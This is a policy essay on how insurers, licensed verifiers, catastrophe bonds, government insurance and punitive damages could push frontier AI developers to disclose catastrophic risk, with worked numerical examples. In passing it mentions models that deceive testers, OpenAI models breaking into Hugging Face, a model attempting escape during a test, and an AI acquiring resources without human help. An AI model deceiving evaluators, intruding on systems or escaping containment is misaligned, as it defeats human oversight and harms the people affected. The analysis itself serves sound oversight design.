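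A mutual would be weaker without a regulator. The research Trout draws on found that nuclear companies kept policing one another partly because they feared stricter government rules, and the NRC could revoke a company's licence if pressure from its peers failed.

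## Insurers in place of licensed verifiers

Few regulators employ people who can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, so some American lawmakers want developers to hire independent verification organizations, the licensed private checkers that the CSIS report also recommends. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes giving the job to liability insurers instead. Weil argues that a verifier loses too little by being lenient, whereas an insurer has to pay for the harm if it misjudges a developer.

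### What licensed verifiers would do

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls one version of licensed verification "regulatory markets". As Weil summarises it, the government licenses private regulators and holds them to its safety standards, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. Supporters expect competing private bodies to understand the technology better than a government agency would, and to update their standards faster.

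*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that meets a private body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The private body would oversee the whole company, because developers update their models almost every week and rules for a particular model soon go out of date. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which turned the idea into model legislation.

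California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, proposed a similar bargain. The state attorney general would have accredited private standard-setters, and developers that met their standards could have earned a shield from tort liability, the duty to pay for harm to others. Weil reports that the bill failed this year. He objects that a shield encourages developers to do no more than the standard requires. Suppose the standard requires ten safeguards, and an eleventh would cost $10m a year and prevent $15m of expected harm. A rich developer would add the eleventh if it faced full liability, but not if it had a complete shield.

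Connecticut enacted a milder version in May 2026. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot, which starts on 1 July 2027 according to BABL AI, an algorithm auditing company. Weil says certification will help companies in court but won't protect them entirely. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026), the verifiers' task is to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes the applicants as users of AI. The pilot may show whether paid verifiers stay honest, but it probably won't show whether they can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

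The most ambitious version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill by September beyond referral to two House committees. The bill would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. It covers companies that in the past three years took in more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI development.

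The verifier could read unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, and its work would also cover models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. If the verifier found that the developer's formal reply to an earlier report had become inaccurate or misleading, it would have seven days to tell the department. It would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model.

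The bill does not require insurance, but it would give an outsider the inspection rights that an underwriter would otherwise have to negotiate, and the findings would go directly to a regulator.

### What a lenient checker loses

Suppose a verifier earns $10m a year from a developer that has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The verifier might lose this customer if it reports honestly. If it passes the developer and the catastrophe happens, it loses its licence, worth perhaps $100m in future profits. The expected cost of leniency is only $2m a year, so the verifier is better off being lenient. An insurer that sold the same developer a $500m policy would expect to pay $10m a year in claims, and would want at least that much in premiums.

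The FRONTIER Act is meant to catch lenient verifiers sooner. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that models the verifier had passed did not meet the safety standard, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. If officials had a 10% chance each year of discovering the leniency, its expected cost to the verifier would rise from $2m to about $12m, slightly more than the fee.

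Licensing can therefore work if officials find bad assessments before they lead to an accident. Weil replies that a government with enough expertise to do this would hardly need private verifiers. That seems too strong, because repeating a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them, and the bill lets the department order a repeat at any time.

The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier that deliberately ignored a flaw could owe nothing for $5bn of damaged property. This protection leaves verifiers with little money at stake, though small firms might refuse the work without it.

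An insurer would also apply a stricter test than the bill does. Under the bill, a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10bn of benefits a year and has a 10% yearly chance of causing $20bn of damage. The expected harm is $2bn a year, so the model could pass. An insurer able to cover all the damage would charge at least $2bn a year, and a $500m safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $1bn in premiums. The verifier's test gives the developer no comparable reason to buy the safeguard.

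### Weil's insurer

Weil would have the government set minimum coverage for different circumstances and check that insurers are solvent. Insurers would assess developers in-house or hire an evaluator, who would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The developer would get no immunity.

Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. Some changes would trigger a new assessment mid-year: a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. This would fill the gap that the British duty of disclosure leaves between renewals. A release of weights is irreversible, so the assessment should come before it.

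Insurers would also charge more for whatever they could not assess, which Weil likens to a tax on opacity. Suppose an insurer cannot tell whether a developer has a 0.5% or a 2% yearly chance of a $1bn loss, so it assumes the higher figure and charges $20m a year. A developer with the lower risk could save $15m a year by showing the insurer its test logs, while one with the higher risk would save nothing. Once the safer developers had shared their logs, the insurer could reasonably treat a refusal as evidence of higher risk.

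The surcharge is the strongest part of Weil's plan for improving honesty, because developers can lower it by showing evidence before the policy begins, and it does not depend on catching a lie after a loss. It does little about questions that nobody can answer, such as whether a model hides its aims from testers. All developers would pay the part of the surcharge that covers those questions, no matter how candid they were.

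Competition could also erode the surcharge, since the developer would still choose and pay its insurer. Suppose three insurers estimate the yearly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and the developer buys from the first for $5m a year. If the true risk is 2%, that insurer expects to lose $15m a year, but it has a 90% chance of collecting $25m over five years without a claim. Weil is right that underpricing costs insurers money in the end, and their shareholders and reinsurers have more reason to worry than a verifier's owners do. But the underwriter who won the customer may have changed jobs before the loss occurs. A law could make it harder to shop for a low estimate by requiring insurers to tell the regulator whenever they refuse a developer, and why.

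Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. A 0.01% yearly chance of a $10bn catastrophe means $1m of expected harm, but it adds only $50,000 to the fair price of a $500m policy. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. An insurer that hid a failed test would clearly deserve to pay. But if another insurer honestly estimated the risk at 0.01% and the catastrophe then happened, nobody could prove the estimate wrong. An insurer liable for honest mistakes could owe far more than its policy limit, and its lawyers would tell it to write down as little as possible. The liability should cover inventing, altering or omitting evidence, but not honest estimates.

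Weil also argues that courts should award punitive damages for near misses. If an incident had a one in ten chance of becoming a $10bn catastrophe, the award might be around $1bn. This would deter recklessness even when no catastrophe had happened, but a developer that could lose $1bn if anyone learned of an incident would be unlikely to tell an underwriter about it.

The government's job would be harder than Weil suggests. To set minimum cover for different circumstances, officials would have to judge how much damage different models could do, and somebody would have to understand the insurers' assessments well enough to notice a false one. Weil rightly points out that better security and containment reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes, so insurers may reduce some risks they never price. This helps less against a model that passes every test by deception.

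### Wiring, crash tests and credit ratings

Weil's historical evidence is mixed. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they paid when bad wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, yet people still trust UL's mark. Weil argues that this is because the buyers of an appliance are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand serious tests, whereas AI can harm strangers. But an electrical fire can also spread to the neighbours, and few buyers could tell a strict test from a lenient one. UL's later history is therefore some evidence that a verifier can stay honest even when the companies it tests pay it. In UL's early years, fires were also common enough for insurers to notice a bad certificate, whereas AI catastrophes would be too rare for that.

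The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a better precedent. American car insurers fund it to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. But the institute serves the whole industry, whereas Weil would have each insurer examine its own customers. The institute can also buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's permission, but nobody can buy a model that a developer keeps private. AI insurers could copy the arrangement by funding a shared testing institute and requiring developers, in every policy, to give it access to their models.

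To show how verification fails, Weil cites the credit-rating agencies, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser used the same example against AIUC. However, the insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on similar securities with its own money, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008. AIG had collected fees for years while losses were rare and then faced enormous ones, as an insurer of frontier developers might. Weil says that bearing the risk is not enough without adequate capital and well-designed rules.

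### The case for keeping the verifiers

Licensed verifiers could start work without waiting for an insurance market, because they need experts and access rather than billions in capital. Frontier developers seem able to buy only a few hundred million dollars of cover. A verifier also has to consider all the losses from a $10bn catastrophe, whereas an insurer with a $500m policy can ignore losses above that limit.

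Legal immunity makes a verifier less careful, but it may also make the verifier more willing than an insurer to tell a regulator what it finds. Unlike an insurer, a verifier with immunity loses nothing when victims win in court.

Fathom (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification and hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of AI developers, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Their support was predictable, since both groups have promoted this kind of verification. Resistance from the companies may be more informative. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that the industry had pushed back against the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft, which suggests that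 some companies do not expect verifiers to be harmless.

The two designs would probably work best together, with the insurer choosing the licensed verifier and reading its unredacted reports. The developer would then be less able to pick a lenient verifier, and the verifier would still have to report to the government.

Weil thinks Congress could add insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a simple amendment, but the amendment would have to exclude insurance payments from the immunity the bill gives verifiers. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from "all claims for loss" arising from a catastrophe caused by a model it has assessed. If an insurer held the licence, it could try to use this clause against victims claiming under its own policy.

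### Who may read the underwriter's file

An underwriter's file on a developer might contain the application, inspection notes, test logs and the reasoning behind the price. The insurer's reinsurers may see it. State insurance examiners can generally inspect a licensed insurer's records, but they mainly look at solvency and the treatment of customers. An AI regulator would have no automatic right to the file.

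Weil presents disclosure as normal because American insurers already file their rates and policy forms with the states. Those filings contain prices and wording for a class of customers, not one customer's failed tests. Some insurers of AI also operate outside state supervision, as Armilla warns its American customers. Lawmakers would need to create a separate duty for insurers to send specific findings to an AI regulator.

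Requiring insurers to share what applicants tell them with a regulator could make applicants more guarded. Suppose telling the insurer about a failed test would raise a developer's premiums by $15m. If the insurer then had to tell a regulator, and there was a 50% chance that the regulator would impose a delay costing the developer $200m, disclosure would cost an expected $115m, making concealment almost eight times as valuable as it would be without the requirement.

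The problem mostly disappears if the developer already has to report the same failure to the regulator. Telling the insurer then adds only the $15m, and a developer that wanted to hide the failure would have to deceive both. So the law could limit routine sharing to facts that developers must report anyway, with an exception for urgent dangers like the one in the nuclear insurers' suspension clause. The regulator would learn little new about an honest developer, but it could catch a dishonest one whose report to the insurer didn't match its report to the regulator.

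Besides contradictions, a regulator would gain most from learning about refusals to insure, cancelled policies and safety conditions the developer had not met. Premiums would be less informative, because a rise from $5m to $20m may mean that the insurer has found a danger or only that reinsurance has become expensive. The regulator should therefore ask for the insurer's estimate of expected losses separately from the price.

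Lawsuits are harder to deal with because plaintiffs in American courts can ask for an insurer's underwriting records if these are relevant to the case. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from public-records requests but does not make them privileged in court. A developer would still worry that a frank answer might reach a jury, unless Congress protected the underwriter's notes while leaving the underlying facts open to plaintiffs.

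### Using the evaluators already inside

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

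These evaluators could do much of the checking for insurers, since few underwriters have the skills to do it themselves. An insurer could ask the developer to let METR confirm particular facts, such as how many times a model failed a test, without giving the insurer the logs. METR works inside both companies, so it might also notice when one of them describes a common problem as unusual.

But the evaluators have no duty to insurers, and developers give them access voluntarily, whereas the FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to give verifiers access. If one of METR's findings added $15m to a premium, a developer might narrow the evaluators' scope or stop inviting them. An insurer that wants to rely on the evaluators should write their access into the policy, so that ending it counts as a change the developer must report. The insurer should also ask for unredacted findings, because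 a redaction that protects a trade secret might also hide a fact the insurer needs.

Insurers could hardly ignore what evaluators publish. If a developer failed to mention a dangerous tendency that METR had already reported, it could argue under British law that the underwriter should have known about it.

### Incident reports and state audits

State reporting laws would let an underwriter compare a developer's insurance application with what it told the government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that from 1 January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. An underwriter could ask for a copy of every report from the past year. A developer that left an incident out of its application would then also have to withhold the report, unless it had already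 broken the law by not filing one.

The insurer still needs to know whether it has received all the reports. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports within 72 hours, but the Commerce Department would keep them confidential and publish only anonymised totals for the whole industry. A small change could let the department, with the developer's consent, tell the insurer how many reports that developer had filed. If the developer gave the insurer three reports and the department had five, the insurer would know that two were missing without learning their confidential contents.

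Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An underwriter should ask for the full report and the auditor's working papers, and find out what the audit covered. Under the federal bill, an annual compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. If Illinois's auditors check only compliance, a developer could pass by running the weak tests it had promised to run.

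In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An insurer could secure those records without waiting for Congress by making automatic logging of every test run a condition of cover. The logs would also help the state's auditors.

Employees are another check on false statements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the earlier federal draft included whistleblower protections, but the July bill has none. Connecticut's new law protects whistleblowers who work on frontier models.

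The federal bill could also remove much of this help before insurers can use it. It would bar states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside assessment or report incidents. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. The bill's own incident reports and audits would replace the state requirements.

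Under the bill, a state might still be able to make developers buy insurance, but it probably could not require the inspections that would make the insurance useful for disclosure. Insurers could insist on inspections in their contracts, as long as they all did.

### Findings for an international agency

An international agency would have few experts and little independent access, so it would depend heavily on evidence from developers. Underwriters could test that evidence before the agency received it. The table lists what underwriters could send the agency.

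| Underwriter's finding | Could the agency receive it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Who insures the developer, for how much and until when | Yes | Proves nothing about safety. |
| A refusal, cancellation or suspension, with the reason | Yes | The reason may be commercial, or vague. |
| Safety conditions that the developer has not met | Yes | The agency needs enough detail to judge the urgency. |
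| Contradictions between the developer's statements and its logs | Yes | Some will be honest mistakes. |
| The insurer's estimate of the yearly risk | Yes | It is an opinion, and insurers will use different methods. |
| Full test logs | Only on the developer's premises | They may contain trade secrets or show how to misuse the model. |

An underwriter's findings would be useful to the agency only if the underwriter had examined more than the developer chose to show it. Suppose 100 developers report to the agency and 20 leave out a serious failed test. An underwriter that reads the original logs and repeats some tests might catch 12 of those omissions. One that reads only a summary the developer prepared for both the underwriter and the agency would catch none, and the agency would wrongly take the two matching documents as confirmation. The underwriter should therefore state in each finding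 which records it saw and which tests it repeated.

A certificate like a tanker's would give the agency only the information in the first row of the table. To provide the rest, a treaty would have to require each member state to make insurers send their findings and to change any confidentiality law that forbids it. The duty should apply both where the developer is based and where the insurer is based, since a syndicate in London might insure a company in California. Insurers should send the findings to the agency and the national regulator at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would do with the department and the developer. Otherwise a government could withhold bad news about its own leading company. Member states would also have to let the agency examine the original logs when two accounts disagreed.

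Governments may refuse the last of these duties if a model has military uses. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so even a strong American verification law would not cover them.

Compulsory insurance might not restrain a state-backed developer, even if its government signed the treaty. The government could pay the developer's premiums and damages, so higher premiums would not make the developer more careful. If the government also owned the insurer, it could dictate the insurer's findings. Other countries could not turn away an uninsured model, as ports can turn away an uninsured tanker, if the developer used it only in its own laboratories. For state-backed developers, the treaty would need inspectors who worked for the agency itself.

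Captives create the same problem on a smaller scale, because the developer owns them and their findings would in effect be its own evidence. A treaty could accept a captive only if an unrelated reinsurer carried a large share of every loss, did its own inspections of the developer and reported directly to the agency. The reinsurer's share should start with the first dollar, because a reinsurer that covered only losses above $1bn would have little reason to look for smaller risks.

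## Losses beyond private cover: catastrophe bonds and a government insurer

An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $20bn of capital sells unlimited cover to two developers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The first developer's catastrophe would cost $20bn, so its expected harm is $20m a year. The second's would cost $2tn, so its expected harm is $2bn a year. The insurer can lose only its $20bn in either case, so its expected loss is $20m a year on each policy and it can charge both developers the same price. The second developer then pays 1% of the expected harm it imposes on others.

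The premium would also not reflect some very valuable safeguards. If the second developer found a way to shrink its worst accident from $2tn to $200bn, it would prevent $1.8bn of expected harm a year, but its premium would stay the same. The insurer would have no financial reason to ask about such a safeguard.

Solvency rules don't close this gap. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically make insurers hold enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. A catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance is rarer, so an insurer could in principle meet the rule without holding any capital for it.

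Liability premiums also leave out harm for which courts don't award damages. Trout and colleagues put the economic cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150bn in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up only $56bn. Much of the rest came from frightened people changing their behaviour, for which a defendant would rarely have to pay. If the law does not hold developers liable at all, insurance will "cease to accurately track risk", in the words of the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

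### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that developers get catastrophe cover from investors instead of insurers. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. (Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to a profile by AI Frontiers, which published the proposal.)

A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond to hedge funds, specialist catastrophe funds and other large investors. The entity would keep their money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. The entity would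 hold enough money from the start to cover the bond's maximum payout.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. They think investors would want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m total would support about $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years, helped by a legal mandate and growing investor confidence. At first, though, each developer would get at most $100m of cover, a third of what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

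Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. If a good rating lowered the coupon from 14% to 10%, a developer with $100m of cover would save $4m a year, too little to change how a large developer behaves. But to get a rating, the developer would have to publish measurements of its risks and let outsiders audit it. Most of the new information would come from those audits, which a law could require without any bond.

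### Reading the coupon

The coupon on a bond that pays out only when damage exceeds $100bn depends on how likely investors think such a catastrophe is, even if the bond itself is worth only $100m. A regulator could use the coupon to gauge that likelihood, which it couldn't do with an ordinary premium. With separate bonds for losses above $1bn, $10bn and $100bn, it could also see how quickly investors think the probability falls as the damage grows.

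The regulator would still have to guess how much of the coupon is compensation for uncertainty. A 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2% plus 10% for uncertainty, or an expected loss of 4% plus 8%. Investors would probably demand extra because an AI catastrophe would also hit technology shares, though Reti and Weil suggest that they could offset this by betting against those shares. The coupon would understate the risk of human extinction, because investors would have no use for their money afterwards and so would charge nothing for that risk.

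Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But a sale could also fail because investors did not understand what they were buying. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds would reveal much, because the bonds are complex and developers know far more than investors do. Someone would still have to do a costly assessment before the sale. (Weil is one of the report's many co-authors, who do not all endorse everything in it.) Even in cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover.

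Trading could in theory reveal some private information. A researcher who knew that a model had failed a test could sell the developer's bond, and the price would fall. But this would probably be illegal insider trading, and any sensible developer would forbid it. The coupon would therefore mostly reflect what outsiders already know.

### Deciding when the bond pays

The bond's terms must define the trigger, the event that makes investors lose their money. Reti and Weil consider using damages awarded by a court, which would be accurate but slow. A measurable event would be faster, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human help. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry. Nobody would then need to establish which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents. Reti and Weil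 think an early bond might combine the first two, with a measurable event putting the money in escrow until a court confirms who is liable.

A reader commenting at AI Frontiers objected that the triggers are the hard part. For example, the money could be in a fund under a human's name, but that human might do whatever the AI system wants. Someone would also have to decide which of an industry's losses AI had caused.

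CSIS describes a similar dispute, worth about $1.4bn, between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. An appeal court ruled in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. A vague trigger in an AI bond could delay payments to victims for just as long.

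The developer might not want the bond to pay. Suppose it has a $100m bond and a catastrophe causes $10bn of damage. Proving that its model was responsible would release the $100m but expose the developer to claims for the full $10bn. It would rather blame someone else, and so would the investors, who would then keep their money. Because the developer has the logs that could show whether its model was responsible, the bond's terms should require an independent party to hold copies from the start.

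### A government that charges for the whole risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government insurer instead. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover catastrophic losses, and a private insurer's capital would not limit the fee, so the government could charge the second developer in the opening example the full $2bn. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay out after human extinction either, but it could still tax the risk beforehand.

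Officials would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, to estimate the probabilities. Developers could not train a new frontier model unless they had taken part in the latest survey. Trout thinks the surveys would cost less than having officials inspect every developer, and would let developers report what their secret test results imply without handing over the results.

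Risk-based fees would improve on the nuclear precedent. The American government used to set a reactor's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed number. Once the owner had chosen the reactor's size, they could not reduce the fee by taking more care.

Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers would donate to projects they wanted, and the government would top up the donations, favouring projects with many donors. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Five donations of $1m would produce $25m in total, while a single donation of $5m would get no top-up. Developers' donations might reveal which dangers worry them, though a company could avoid supporting any project that drew attention to its own problems.

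### Paying for honest estimates

Nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that may never happen, so the government would need another way to reward honesty. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. A respondent who chooses answer *k* receives

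score = log(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + α × Σⱼ *s*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ).

Here *s*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose that answer, and *g*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers *j*, and *p*ⱼ is this respondent's prediction of the share who chose *j*. The sum is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets the weight given to accurate predictions.

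Suppose many experts must say whether a planned model's chance of causing a $20bn disaster within a year is "high" (2%) or "low" (0.5%). They all start out believing it equally likely that 60% of experts have seen worrying evidence or that only 20% have. An expert who has seen worrying evidence thinks the 60% case three times as likely as the 20% case, and so predicts that 50% will say "high". An expert who has seen reassuring evidence predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

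| Answer | Score if 60% say "high" | Score if 20% say "high" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| "Low" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

The worried expert gives the first column a 75% chance, so the expected score is 0.11 for answering "high" and −0.19 for answering "low". For the reassured expert, the expected score is 0.05 for the honest answer, "low", and −0.28 for "high". Both do best by answering honestly, because people tend to expect an opinion to be more common if they hold it themselves.

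This result requires a large group of respondents who care only about their scores and expect nearly everyone else to answer honestly. They must also start with the same background beliefs, so that they differ only in their evidence. AI experts hardly meet this last condition, since many have disagreed for years about basic questions. Trout cites experiments that fit the theory but wants more tests.

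Respondents must also not know the result in advance. If everyone knows that 10% of experts will say "high" and 90% will say "low", their predictions will be exactly right and both answers will score zero. Trout would therefore bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. But if the government published the results each year, they would give everyone a good forecast of the next survey.

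### What the survey would miss

Developers pay a fee that rises with the estimates, so they have a reason to understate the risk. Suppose the fee is the average estimate of 100 respondents multiplied by $20bn. A worried developer that says "low" instead of "high" cuts the average by 0.015 percentage points and its own fee by $3m. It gives up about 0.3 points of its score, so the government would have to pay roughly $10m per point to make honesty worthwhile. At that rate, an honest independent expert who said "high" when only 20% agreed would lose almost $6m, so the government would need to use much smaller stakes for independent experts than for developers.

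Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, but it can raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the danger. Although this would still give developers a reason to lie, Trout sees it as useful because it discourages them from conspiring to understate the risk.

Developers could profit substantially by colluding. If all five in the example agreed to say "low", each would save $15m in fees and still give up only about $3m in survey payments. Ignoring a developer's own answer would reduce the gain only to about $12m, because the other four's false answers would still lower its fee. Any of them could secretly break the agreement, and Trout would encourage this with heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

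Most respondents would therefore have to be independent experts. If only the five developers answered, each answer would move the result by 20 percentage points. A developer with reassuring evidence could help make "high" surprisingly common by choosing it. In the example, its advantage from answering honestly would drop from 0.33 points to less than 0.01, counting only the first part of the score.

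Adding independent experts solves that problem but makes it harder to learn a secret. Suppose one developer knows that its new model failed a dangerous test. The other 99 respondents don't know, and they correctly predict that about 10% will say "high" and 90% "low". The developer's score is close to zero whichever answer it gives, so it has no reason to admit the danger, and doing so would leave it $3m worse off. The method can combine evidence that many experts partly share, but it gives little reward for revealing a fact that only one respondent knows.

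The government might do better by anonymously surveying each developer's safety staff, several of whom would know about the failed test, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. These groups would be small, so the scoring would be less reliable, and employees with shares in the company would have reason to keep quiet. Trout's survey could price the industry's overall risk, but an inspector with access to the test logs would be more likely to find a particular developer's hidden failure.

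### Federal reinsurance

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. Stetler argues that this system would also help detect emerging threats early.

The pool could give insurers the regular claims data they lack. But because it would not pay for catastrophes, developers would have less reason to watch one another for catastrophic risks than reactor owners have under the nuclear industry's shared layer. CSIS prefers a version closer to the nuclear one, in which private insurance would cover about the first $500m of losses, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would come next, and the government would come last.

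The American terrorism insurance programme shows that federal reinsurance can support the supply of cover. Private terrorism insurance almost disappeared after the 2001 attacks, and Congress responded by promising to share insurers' largest losses. The programme applies only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses reach a threshold. Insurers pay a deductible and a share of the losses above it. No event has ever triggered the programme, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). In September the Senate voted to extend it from the end of 2027 to 2034, but the House had passed a different version.

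The programme is a poor model for getting honest information out of policyholders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that insurers typically include 30% to 35% of terrorism cover in broader policies without a specific charge, so those customers have no separate price from which to learn about their risk. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

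Federal reinsurance can also weaken an insurer's incentive to check developers' answers. Suppose the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above $1bn, so the insurer pays $2.8bn of a $10bn loss. If a developer's false answer hides an extra 1% yearly chance of that loss, the insurer's expected cost rises by $28m a year, compared with $100m without reinsurance. The insurer would therefore be willing to spend far less on detecting the false answer.

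The government could offset this by attaching conditions to its help. Stetler would make access to the system depend on eligibility criteria that change over time, and Trout and colleagues suggest asking for security measures, transparency and financial contributions in return for the backstop. They also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models. This would avoid a problem in terrorism insurance, where insurers can't get data on attempted attacks for national security reasons, according to an insurance lobbyist who spoke to Hemenway. Federal reinsurance with such conditions could bring out a good deal of private information, but the information would come from inspections and government tests rather than from the reinsurance itself.

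CSIS proposes that Congress define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. If that official relied on the developer's account of the failure, the developer could influence whether the programme paid. The official would therefore need the original logs, as a judge would in a dispute over a catastrophe bond.

### Fining a near miss as if it were a catastrophe

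Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still have money. Suppose an accident did $10m of damage but had a 1% chance of becoming a $100bn catastrophe. A developer with $5bn of assets could not pay for the catastrophe, but it could pay punitive damages of $1bn, which is 1% of $100bn.

Trout's 2024 paper on the government insurer raises several objections to punitive damages for small harms that indicate a catastrophic risk. This would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reliably indicate such a risk may be hard to find, and courts would make rough and inconsistent estimates of the connection between the two. Developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving their safeguards. Uncertainty about the awards would also make private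 insurers more reluctant to offer cover.

A near miss also reaches a court only if there is a victim who can sue. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, which announced the intrusion. But if a model tries to escape during a test and the barrier holds, nobody outside the laboratory has suffered a loss or has any reason to know about the attempt, so a court would never see some of the most useful warnings.

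The damages would give developers a strong reason to hide the rest. In the example, a developer that reports the accident owes $1.01bn. If it stays silent and has a 30% chance of being caught, its expected cost is $303m. To make silence unprofitable, the court would have to charge about $3.4bn for a concealed accident, and the developer might be unable to pay that much, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

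A discount for prompt reporting would be more practical. If the developer owed only $200m in total for an accident it reported, and the full $1.01bn for one it concealed, reporting would cost less on average than concealing the accident with a 30% risk of discovery. But the discount would also weaken the penalty for causing the accident. NASA's reporting system for pilots, which CSIS wants to copy for AI, goes further by giving people who report near misses some protection from enforcement. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Weil's damages would discourage AI developers from reporting unless lawmakers combined them with a large discount and a legal duty to report.
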